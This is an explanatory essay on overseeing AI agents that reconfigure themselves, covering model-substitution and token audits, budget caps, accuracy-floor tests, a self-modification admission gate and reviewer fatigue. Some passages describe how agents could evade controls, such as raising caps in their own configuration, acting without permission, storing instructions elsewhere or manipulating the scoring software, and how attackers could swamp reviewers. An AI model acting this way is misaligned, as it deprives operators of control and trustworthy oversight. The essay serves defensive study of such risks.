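The third step was tested with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each model had to retrieve a customer record through one of two equivalent routes, or wait. In the first group of runs, the model received only the task. In the second, it also received a table showing the same healthy measurements for both routes, to test whether the table's presence alone made a difference. In the third, the table showed the host's actual measurements.

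Agrawal and Nagpal calculated the cost of a route, in milliseconds, as

$$c = \ell + 10{,}000\,p_f + 10{,}000\,q,$$

where $\ell$ is the route's recent average latency and $p_f$ is the share of recent requests that failed. The value of $q$ is 1 if the host has classed the route as down after repeated failures, and 0 otherwise. A model's regret is the cost of the route it chose minus the cost of the better route. Waiting has a separate penalty.

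| What the model saw | Records retrieved | Average regret | Records retrieved in a live test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 47 of 72 | 4,826 ms | 6 of 9 |
| Task and identical healthy values | 50 of 72 | 4,252 ms | 5 of 9 |
| Task and actual measurements | 69 of 72 | 131 ms | 9 of 9 |

Models given the actual measurements picked the better route in all but three cases, when both routes were performing badly and the model waited. Most of the regret in the other groups comes from the 10,000 ms penalties, so it reflects a risk of failure more than actual delay.

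In the live test, Agrawal and Nagpal introduced faults into real connections. In 17 of the 18 decisions in the first two groups, the models chose the route mentioned first in the task. Without useful measurements, they seem to have chosen by habit.

The scores depend on the facts the models saw, so a model could get a perfect score by reading a small table correctly. Ordinary software could do that too, and Agrawal and Nagpal say routine switching between equivalent routes should stay with such software. They did not test choices between options that differ in price or quality, which the support agent has to make. They also did not test the host's second check separately, for example by letting the measurements go out of date before the model acted.

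The design is still useful for keeping records. The facts shown to the model, the available actions, the choice and the final check all pass through the host, so the host could write almost the entire decision record. The agent would only have to supply its reason for the choice.

### Whether the provider serves the model it names

Even a careful host records the model name that the provider gives it, but the provider might be running a compressed version or a different model under that name. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* calls the covert use of a different model "model substitution". A company that tested the original model for safety might then be using one that refuses far fewer harmful requests.

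Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for such changes. An auditor sends the same prompts to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, several times each, and counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. The auditor then averages these counts over pairs of answers from the trusted copy ($k_{\text{ref}}$), pairs from the provider ($k_{\text{api}}$), and pairs with one answer from each ($k_{\text{cross}}$). The distance between the two sources is

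$$D = k_{\text{ref}} + k_{\text{api}} - 2k_{\text{cross}}.$$

If both sources run the same model, the three averages should be about equal and $D$ close to zero. Suppose two answers from the same source agree on 12 tokens on average, but answers from different sources agree on 8. Then $D = 12 + 12 - 16 = 8$. The auditor shuffles the answers between the two sources many times, recalculating $D$ each time, to see whether chance could explain this result.

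With ten answers per prompt, the test detected compressed or watermarked models with a median success rate of 77.4%. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made.) In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models. An endpoint is the address at which a provider offers a model. Eleven endpoints served models that differed from the versions Meta had released, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

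A difference can come from compression, a watermark or a badly implemented setting, so those 11 results don't prove that anyone meant to deceive. The test is also less reliable at detecting a switch to a smaller model in the same family, which is where a provider might be most tempted to save money. A version that compared characters instead of tokens always detected a switch between unrelated models, but it distinguished Llama 3.1 70B from the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B only 75% of the time.

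Closed models such as GPT and Claude are harder to audit because customers have no trusted copy to compare against. The support company could save today's answers and compare them with next month's. That would reveal a change, but not whether the model was the right one to begin with.

The official endpoint can serve as the reference for checking a reseller. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined unofficial services that sell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers don't offer it. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers and tested three of them in detail. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a fingerprint test, which tries to identify a model from its answers to chosen questions. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 83.82% of the time through Google but only about 37% through the resellers.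 Zhang and colleagues stress that a fingerprint is probabilistic evidence, not proof of which model answered. The results don't apply to the other 14 services or to official providers.

*KBF* (2026) describes another audit that compares a reseller with the official endpoint. Neither this audit nor Zhang and colleagues' can show whether the official endpoint serves the advertised model, because both use that endpoint as the standard.

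A dishonest provider could also try to cheat an audit. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers providers that recognise test questions and treat them differently, or that mix the correct model's answers with a substitute's. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tries to make this harder by using natural questions and sending each only once, so that the audit looks like ordinary traffic. A support company has plenty of natural questions, though it would have to remove its customers' personal details before reusing them.

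### Whether anyone can check hidden reasoning tokens

OpenTelemetry tells programs to use the provider's total for tokens read when there is one. Customers also depend on the provider for the number of reasoning tokens, which they can't count if they can't see the full reasoning. *CoIn* (2025) notes that these hidden tokens often make up most of the bill. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) warns of "token inflation", where a provider adds hidden tokens to raise the bill without necessarily improving the answer. It argues that an audit should check whether the reported number is reasonable for the question and answer, and whether the tokens contributed to the result.

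*CoIn* proposes that a trusted third party audit the hidden tokens, and reports detecting up to 94.7% of inflated counts. But in *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that token audits are unreliable when their evidence comes from the provider, and they call for evidence that the provider doesn't control. These papers examine what a dishonest provider could do, but don't show that any major provider has done it.

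The company can use the host's own clock as a rough check on billed token counts. If a model usually writes about 80 tokens a second, a reply billed at 8,000 tokens should take about 100 seconds. If such replies keep arriving in 20 seconds, the company has reason to question the count, although faster hardware would also shorten the time.

Exaggerated token counts would do little harm to the detection of unusual runs if the exaggeration were constant. If a provider always reported 20% too many tokens, the average and the standard deviation would both be 20% too high, so each run would be the same number of standard deviations from the average. A change in the exaggeration would be more misleading, because it would look like a change in the agent's behaviour.

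### Storage, privacy and unread records

One objection to keeping all these records is the cost of storage. If each of the support agent's run records takes two kilobytes, 10,000 a day add up to about 7 gigabytes a year. One decision record a night adds almost nothing. The full text takes much more space. A request with a dozen model calls of 10,000 tokens each produces nearly half a megabyte of text, which adds up to about 1.8 terabytes a year for the whole service. Much of this is repetition, because each call includes the conversation so far. The company can save most of the space by storing each message, prompt and tool description once and referring to it by number.

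Privacy is a more serious problem, because a fraud report may contain a customer's name, card number and recent purchases. OpenTelemetry makes recording messages optional and warns that they are likely to contain personal data. Decision records like number 212 don't need any customer's words. A run record without them is enough to attribute an answer, but reproducing the answer requires the message that led to it.

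The company could delete messages after 30 days and keep everything else for longer, but it could then only attribute an old answer, not reproduce it. Critical requests are both the most useful to reproduce and the most sensitive to store, so any time limit is a compromise. Wang recommends deciding, before recording any text, what to filter, how long to keep the text and who may read it.

Critics can also argue that nobody will read the records. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely looked at their agents' reasoning, and a bigger log wouldn't have changed that. Too much detail can also make a log harder to use. Greptime reports that OpenTelemetry stopped recording each message as a separate event because long conversations produced so many events that people struggled to search them.

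Records can be useful even if nobody reads them every day. After her team noticed a decline in Claude Code, Stella Laurenzo analysed her session files, which are run records. To explain the decline, Anthropic needed the kind of information kept in decision records: which settings and instructions it had changed, when and why.

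## Budgets, accuracy floors and approval of changes

Users had put up with the decline in Claude Code for weeks before Anthropic used its records to explain it. To prevent a decline like that, an operator has to control which changes take effect. The operator can freeze the agent's rules, allow changes within limits that people approved beforehand, or allow any change and monitor the results.

### Three policies

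The support company can freeze its routing rule and still use both models, sending critical requests to the large one and the rest to the small one. At current prices, further switching between them could save at most another $18 a day. Because a frozen rule doesn't change, everything the company learns about it stays relevant, and the evidence improves every week. But the rule can still get worse if customers start reporting new kinds of fraud or a provider withdraws a model. A company that rents its models also can't freeze them completely.

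With approved limits, the agent can change its configuration only in ways that people have already tested. The support company might let it use either model at any of three effort levels for routine requests, but forbid it to move fraud reports off the large model. The agent can then respond to an outage within seconds, and no customer gets an untested configuration. But someone has to think of each useful change in advance. Few people would have guessed, for example, that the best pair of models on HotpotQA would use the cheapest one as its planner.

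An agent that may change anything could find such a combination on its own. Monitoring also tests the combination on real customers' requests, which no evaluation set fully represents. This policy works well when mistakes do little harm and are easy to see and reverse, as with a wrong answer about opening hours, but badly for critical requests. If the agent moved all critical requests to the small model and the company took a week to notice, about 490 more customers would get a wrong answer. The monitor might also stop working when the agent made the switch, as Dubey's did when the model changed.

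A company can apply different policies to different parts of the same agent. It could let the agent experiment with how it handles routine requests, require a test before any change to how it handles critical ones, and freeze the rules about customers' personal data.

### Caps on spending, time and steps

A budget cap limits what the agent can spend under any of these policies. Before each model call, the host software adds the most that the call could cost, $c_{\max}$, to what the run has already spent, $s$. It makes the call only if

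$$s + c_{\max} \le B,$$

where $B$ is the cap. Suppose a run with a cap of $0.30 has spent $0.22, and the next call would read 10,000 tokens and write up to 2,000. At the March 2026 prices for Claude Opus 4.6, that call could cost $0.10, so the host refuses it. A host that checked the total only after each call could overspend by two cents here, or by nearly $2 if the agent started 20 such calls at once.

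Caps on time and steps catch faults that a spending cap can miss. A time cap will stop a run that spends almost nothing while it waits for a broken tool. A step cap will stop a loop of calls so cheap that the spending cap would allow hundreds of them. Each cap has to cover the whole task, including any helper agents.

The agent shouldn't enforce these limits itself. If it can rewrite its configuration, it can also raise a cap stored there, perhaps because longer runs have scored better. Bai and colleagues also found that agents tend to underestimate their own spending. The Amazon Web Services guidance page *Reasoning and execution cost optimization* treats token budgets and caps on repeated steps as an early stage of good practice. At a later stage, Amazon's control software enforces the limits "rather than relying on agent self-restraint". Amazon sells that software, and the page reports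 no measurements of how well the approach works.

Enforcement only works on actions that pass through the enforcer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) describes several levels of protection. The weakest relies on configuring the agent to ask for permission, but the agent can still act without asking. A gateway is stronger if it is the agent's only route to its tools. The strongest is a sandbox, where the agent has no direct access to files, networks or payments and a guard carries out each permitted operation. Turan's own system uses the weakest level, and he leaves the stronger ones to future work.

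Caps can also cause harm by blocking an agent's checks on its own work, which usually come at the end of a run, when the budget is nearly gone. Suppose the support agent spends $0.08 drafting a reply to a fraud report, and looking up the transactions to check it would cost another $0.03. With a cap of $0.10, the host blocks the check. If the host then sends the draft anyway, the reply is unverified because checking it would have gone $0.01 over the cap.

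Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* that a length cap cut off some of their checks. They tested new rules by replaying old customer-service conversations and set the cap in agent turns. The benchmark counted individual messages instead, so many replays ended before they reached the behaviour the rule was meant to change.

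Stopping partway through a task can be worse than never starting it. If the support agent blocks a customer's card and reaches its budget cap before ordering a new one, the customer is left without a card and may not know why. If the agent issues a refund but stops before recording it, the next run may issue the refund again.

The host can prevent most of this harm by reserving part of the budget. At 80% of the cap, for example, it could refuse new work but still allow the agent to check and finish what it has started. The agent should begin a group of linked actions only if enough money and time remain for all of them. A reference number on each refund would let the payment system ignore duplicates. If the agent still runs out of budget, the host should pass the case to a person with a list of completed steps rather than send an unfinished answer.

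A daily cap needs particular care because it affects whoever writes late in the day, as in the earlier data-breach example. Alerting the manager when spending passed $150 would have flagged the unusual day without moving the last fraud reports to the small model.

### Turning the accuracy floor into a test

An accuracy floor is meant to limit how much accuracy the agent gives up to stay under its spending cap. But the company can only compare the floor with measured accuracy, which varies by chance. It therefore needs a rule for deciding when the evidence is good enough.

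Suppose the company will accept a new configuration if its accuracy on critical requests is no more than two percentage points below the current 95%. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. The company approves the change only if the data rule out a larger fall with 95% confidence. It has to limit two kinds of mistake:

- If the new configuration is really two points worse, it should pass at most 5% of the time.
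- If it is really as good as the old one, it should pass at least 80% of the time. This probability is the test's power.

When both configurations have accuracy $p$ and the margin is $\delta$, each needs about

$$n = \frac{(z_{0.95} + z_{0.80})^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2} = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times 2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05}{0.02^2} \approx 1{,}470$$

checked cases. The two $z$ values come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80% above. The factor of 2 appears because chance affects both measurements.

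If the company splits its 200 critical requests a day equally between the old and new configurations, the test takes about 15 days. By then, an agent that reconfigures itself every night will have made about 15 more changes, and the result will apply to a configuration it replaced two weeks earlier. With one day's data, 100 cases for each configuration, the same test could rule out only falls in accuracy larger than about 7.7 points. A fall of that size would mean about 15 more wrong answers to critical requests every day.

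The company could finish in just over a week if it already had 1,470 checked answers from the old configuration and sent every critical request to the new one. But it would expose every customer who made one to an unproven configuration, and it might mistake a change in their requests for a change in the agent. A margin of four points would also save time, because it needs only a quarter as many cases, but it would allow up to eight extra wrong answers a day instead of four.

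A test with too few cases is usually inconclusive. *Stateful CARS* (2026), a paper on agents that must follow set policies, applied a margin of ten points to 15 customer-service tasks. Four of six versions failed only because the uncertainty was larger than the margin. Two versions with the same Claude Haiku configuration scored 13.3 points below and 13.3 points above the comparison. The paper concludes that the test would need 10 to 100 times as many tasks.

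The company therefore has to decide in advance what to do when the evidence is insufficient. *AgentAssay* (2026) argues that tests of agents should allow a third verdict, inconclusive, in addition to pass and fail. For critical requests, it is sensible to keep the old configuration when the result is inconclusive.

Even a well-designed test can let accuracy decline over time. If each new configuration may be two points worse than the one before, five approvals could take accuracy from 95% to 85%. The company should compare every candidate with the original configuration, not the latest one. It should also limit how often the agent can propose a new configuration. If the agent proposes 20, each two points worse than the original, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

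### Replay and separate floors

The company can test much faster by replaying old critical requests whose right answers it knows. Because both configurations answer the same requests, it can look only at the cases where one is right and the other wrong. If these make up a share $q$ of all cases and the two configurations are equally accurate, the test needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times q}{\delta^2}.$$

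If the two make mistakes independently, $q$ is 9.5% and the company needs 1,470 old requests. If they mostly fail on the same hard requests and $q$ is 4%, it needs about 620. The support agent receives about 620 critical requests in just over three days.

Running each request once can be misleading, though, because an agent may get it right on one attempt and wrong on the next. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) raises this problem with its own results for software-repair agents. The standard test for paired results treats each outcome as fixed, so it doesn't show how much a second run would differ. The paper therefore includes repeat runs of part of its experiment, and the support company could also run each old request several times.

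Repetition can be expensive. *AgentAssay* gives the example of 50 scenarios with 100 runs each. At $5 to $15 a run, one check of a complex agent would cost $25,000 to $75,000. The support agent's requests are much cheaper. Even on the large model, 1,470 of them cost $147, so the main expense is staff time. At five minutes per answer, checking the 2,940 answers in the live test would take 245 hours. Replay avoids most of that work when a program can compare the new answers with known ones.

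Some tests don't need known answers. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends checking relationships that should hold in every run. For example, changing only the customer's name in a fraud report shouldn't change whether the agent considers the charge fraudulent.

Replay also can't cover cases where the reconfigured agent asks the customer a new question, because the old conversation contains no reply, or where it requests information that nobody stored. The recorded cases go out of date too, like any fixed set of reference tasks. A company could use replay to reject bad changes overnight, then introduce the remaining ones gradually while it collects live evidence.

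A separate accuracy floor for critical requests prevents good results on routine requests from hiding a fall in accuracy on critical ones. It also lets the company catch the worst changes with few test cases. Suppose the company replays 20 critical requests and rejects any configuration that gets at least five wrong. It would reject the small model, which has 60% accuracy, about 95% of the time, and a configuration with 95% accuracy only about once in 400 tries. The company needs 1,470 cases only to rule out small declines.

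But every additional floor needs its own evidence. Refund disputes make up 60 of the 200 critical requests a day, so a live comparison on disputes alone would take about 49 days. Several floors together can also block good changes. If an equally good configuration has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only an 11% chance of passing them all. The company should therefore reserve separate floors for the few kinds of request where a mistake does serious harm.

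### The Self-Healing Harness

An admission gate is an external test that a change made by the agent must pass before it becomes permanent. Tayebati and colleagues built one, called the Self-Healing Harness, and tested it with agents that write rules for themselves in ordinary language. A rule might tell the agent to check a file's location before deleting anything. The model itself stays the same, so people can read each rule and remove it if necessary.

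The harness works in four steps:

1. It scores the agent's progress after every turn. It raises a warning if the best score is still below 0.5 after ten turns without a meaningful gain, or if the score falls more than 0.15 below its peak.
2. It records the problem in a workspace outside the agent.
3. The agent reads the warning, inspects what went wrong and proposes a rule.
4. The harness tests the rule and decides whether to keep it.

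For the test, the harness replays up to three sessions with the same kind of failure and up to two protected cases, in which something had previously gone well. Let $\Delta_j(s_i)$ be the change in measurement $j$ when the agent repeats session $s_i$ with the new rule, and let $\hat{\jmath}$ be the measurement that the rule is meant to improve. All scores run from 0 to 1. The harness keeps the rule only if

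$$\Delta_{\hat{\jmath}}(s_i) \ge 0.05 \ \text{ for at least one failed session,}$$

$$\Delta_j(s_i) > -0.05 \ \text{ for every measurement in every replayed session.}$$

A large improvement therefore can't compensate for damage elsewhere. If replay is impossible or gives no clear result, the harness monitors the next three sessions instead. It keeps the rule if the failure stops or becomes rare enough. This forward trial has no protected cases, so it can't detect damage to anything else.

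Tayebati and colleagues compared agents with and without the harness in 16 pairs of runs. They used four models and four sets of tasks, covering office apps, command-line work, and airline and retail customer service. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the harness kept 1,244. Replay decided about 800 cases.

| Result of the replay | Number of rules | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed the target without detected damage | 420 | Keep |
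| Fixed the target but damaged a protected case | 211 | Reject |
| Did not fix the target | 172 | Reject |

Replay rejected 383 rules, 55% of which had fixed the problem they were written for. A gate that checked only whether a rule fixed its target problem would have kept 631 rules, a third of which had damaged something that used to work. The support agent's rule for refund disputes would probably fail a replay test, but only if the protected cases included a disputed charge.

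The true share of damaging rules could be higher or lower. The harness checked no more than two protected cases at a time and didn't choose them for relevance, so it must have missed some damage. It may also have rejected harmless rules by chance. A replay compares four measurements in each of five sessions, for 20 comparisons in total. If each measurement had an independent 3% chance of falling by 0.05 at random, the gate would reject 46% of harmless rules. Tayebati and colleagues acknowledge that they did not repeat the replays to see how often the verdicts agreed.

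Forward trials, the weaker test, settled about 1,500 of the 2,306 proposals. On the command-line tasks, where replay was impossible, the harness kept all 70 rules the agents proposed.

Average task scores were higher with the harness in all 16 pairs, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in only two. The score rose from 0.701 to 0.723 on the office tasks with GPT-5.6 Terra, and from 0.669 to 0.701 on the retail tasks with Claude Sonnet 5. The share of tasks that an agent completed in all four attempts rose in 12 pairs and stayed the same in the other four. The consistent direction is encouraging, but the pairs share tasks and models, so the 16 results are not independent.

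These gains don't show that testing rules first is better than admitting them and monitoring afterwards. Tayebati and colleagues describe the experiment that would test this, in which the agent adopts every rule immediately and the harness checks for damage only later, but they did not run it. The agents without the harness couldn't write lasting rules at all, so some of the benefit may come from having rules rather than from testing them first.

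Rules that pass individually can still do harm together. On the office tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna, the agent with the harness scored 0.017 higher than the one without it in the first quarter of the run, but 0.016 lower in the last. Over the same period, its average number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. The rules may have contradicted each other, or there may have been too many for the agent to use well. The harness also retests the whole set of rules, but only on stored sessions, and it looks for drops of at least 0.05 in a single session, so it could miss a small decline spread over many tasks.

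The harness raised the cost of running the agents from $177.06 to $211.46, and repairs added another $92.90, for a total of 1.72 times the baseline. At that ratio, the support company's bill would rise from $118 to about $203 a day, which is hard to justify for rules that save $5.40. Tayebati and colleagues report that tasks took roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long with the harness, although their table includes a retail run that went from 20 to 175 seconds per attempt, nearly nine times as long. Most of the delay comes from scoring each turn before the next one begins. A company that only wanted to test new rules could do so overnight, without making customers wait.

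Tayebati and colleagues assume the agent is not trying to defeat the gate. The agent can't edit the gate, the scores or the stored cases, but the design doesn't protect against an agent that stores instructions somewhere else or manipulates the software that scores it. New rules affect the agent's behaviour while the harness is testing them, so a harmful rule can do damage before the gate rejects it. The gate can also miss a rule that stops the agent from refusing dangerous requests, because the measurements cover only how well the agent completes its tasks.

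### How much people can review

A person could approve each change instead of a gate. Turan examines how much one person can review, using 125 actions an agent might propose, such as installing software or deleting files. He labelled them himself and deliberately included many difficult ones.

Even attentive reviewers may disagree about which actions are risky. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes. The pragmatic one considered 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Their agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Human reviewers might agree more or less than that.

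Turan then simulated a reviewer who gets tired. If $\ell$ is the number of actions already reviewed and $C$ is the reviewer's capacity, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr).$$

The guard allows actions with low risk scores and sends the others to the reviewer. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action at first, half of them after 50 reviews, and the minimum of 20% after 65.

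| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, reviewing a well-chosen part worked better than reviewing everything. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. When the guard sent 88% of harmless actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success. When the guard sent only 26%, the attack started to work at about 100 harmless actions.

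These results follow from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. Turan did not test real people, so the numbers are illustrations, not staffing advice. Still, his argument supports reviewing changes to the rules instead of individual answers. The support agent writes one decision record a night but answers 200 critical requests a day. A manager can read one record carefully but would probably stop paying attention long before the 200th answer.

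A fresh reviewer can still approve a bad change. Decision 212 moved refund disputes to the small model, and its figures would not have worried a manager who didn't open the evaluation set. A separate accuracy floor for disputes would have caught the mistake more reliably.

*Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (Luo and Ding, 2026) models when a person should review a long piece of AI work if they can check it only a few times. In the model, the agent's errors grow the longer it works alone. If the error is one unit in the first step after a review, two in the second, and so on, two gaps of five steps produce 30 units in total, while gaps of two and eight produce 39. Equal spacing would be best if every review took the same effort. But later reviews take more effort because there is more work to inspect, so the best schedule has frequent reviews at the start and longer gaps later.

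Luo and Ding tested this on literature reviews and web pages, not on agents that change their own rules. The support company could apply the idea by checking a new rule after one day, then three days, then two weeks. It should restart this schedule whenever the agent changes the rule, because the earlier checks no longer apply.

### What the law says about systems that change in use

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. A customer-support agent usually isn't one, but an agent that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness usually is. Three of the Act's articles cover records and human oversight:

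- Article 12 requires the system to be able to log events automatically throughout its life, including events that help to identify a substantial modification.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it.
- Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent people, monitor its operation and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

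None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the three articles without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities.

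Systems in use before the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. An adaptive agent could therefore lose its exemption by changing itself, which gives its operator a legal reason to stop it from adapting. The Omnibus does not specify whether a new model or routing rule counts as a significant design change.

According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, Article 43(4) requires a high-risk system to undergo a new conformity assessment, the official check that it meets the requirements, after any substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn in use, a change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and described it in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page describes this learning as automatically adapting how the system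 carries out its functions.

This amounts to a policy of approved limits. An agent that switches among six configurations, all tested at the first assessment, should fit the exception fairly easily, whereas one that invents new configurations may not. For most of the uses listed in the Act, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so the strength of the limits depends largely on the provider. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 43, but the article can have little effect until the rules that define high-risk systems apply.

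The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical software. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in 2022, and the FDA completed its guidance on them for AI software in December 2024. A plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the agreed methods and the results meet the agreed criteria. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

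FDA plans can cover changes that software makes automatically as well as those that engineers make. For software that reads medical scans, a plan might allow retraining only on images from a new type of scanner, and only if accuracy stays above a separate floor set for each group of patients. The FDA must approve the plan beforehand, whereas most assessments under the AI Act do not need a regulator's approval.

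The plans suit changes that a manufacturer can name in advance. An agent that writes its own rules is harder to cover, because its operator can describe the kinds of rule it may write and the tests each must pass, but not the rules themselves. In its guidance, the FDA asks for specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, so a plan that described only the tests for admitting new rules might be too general.
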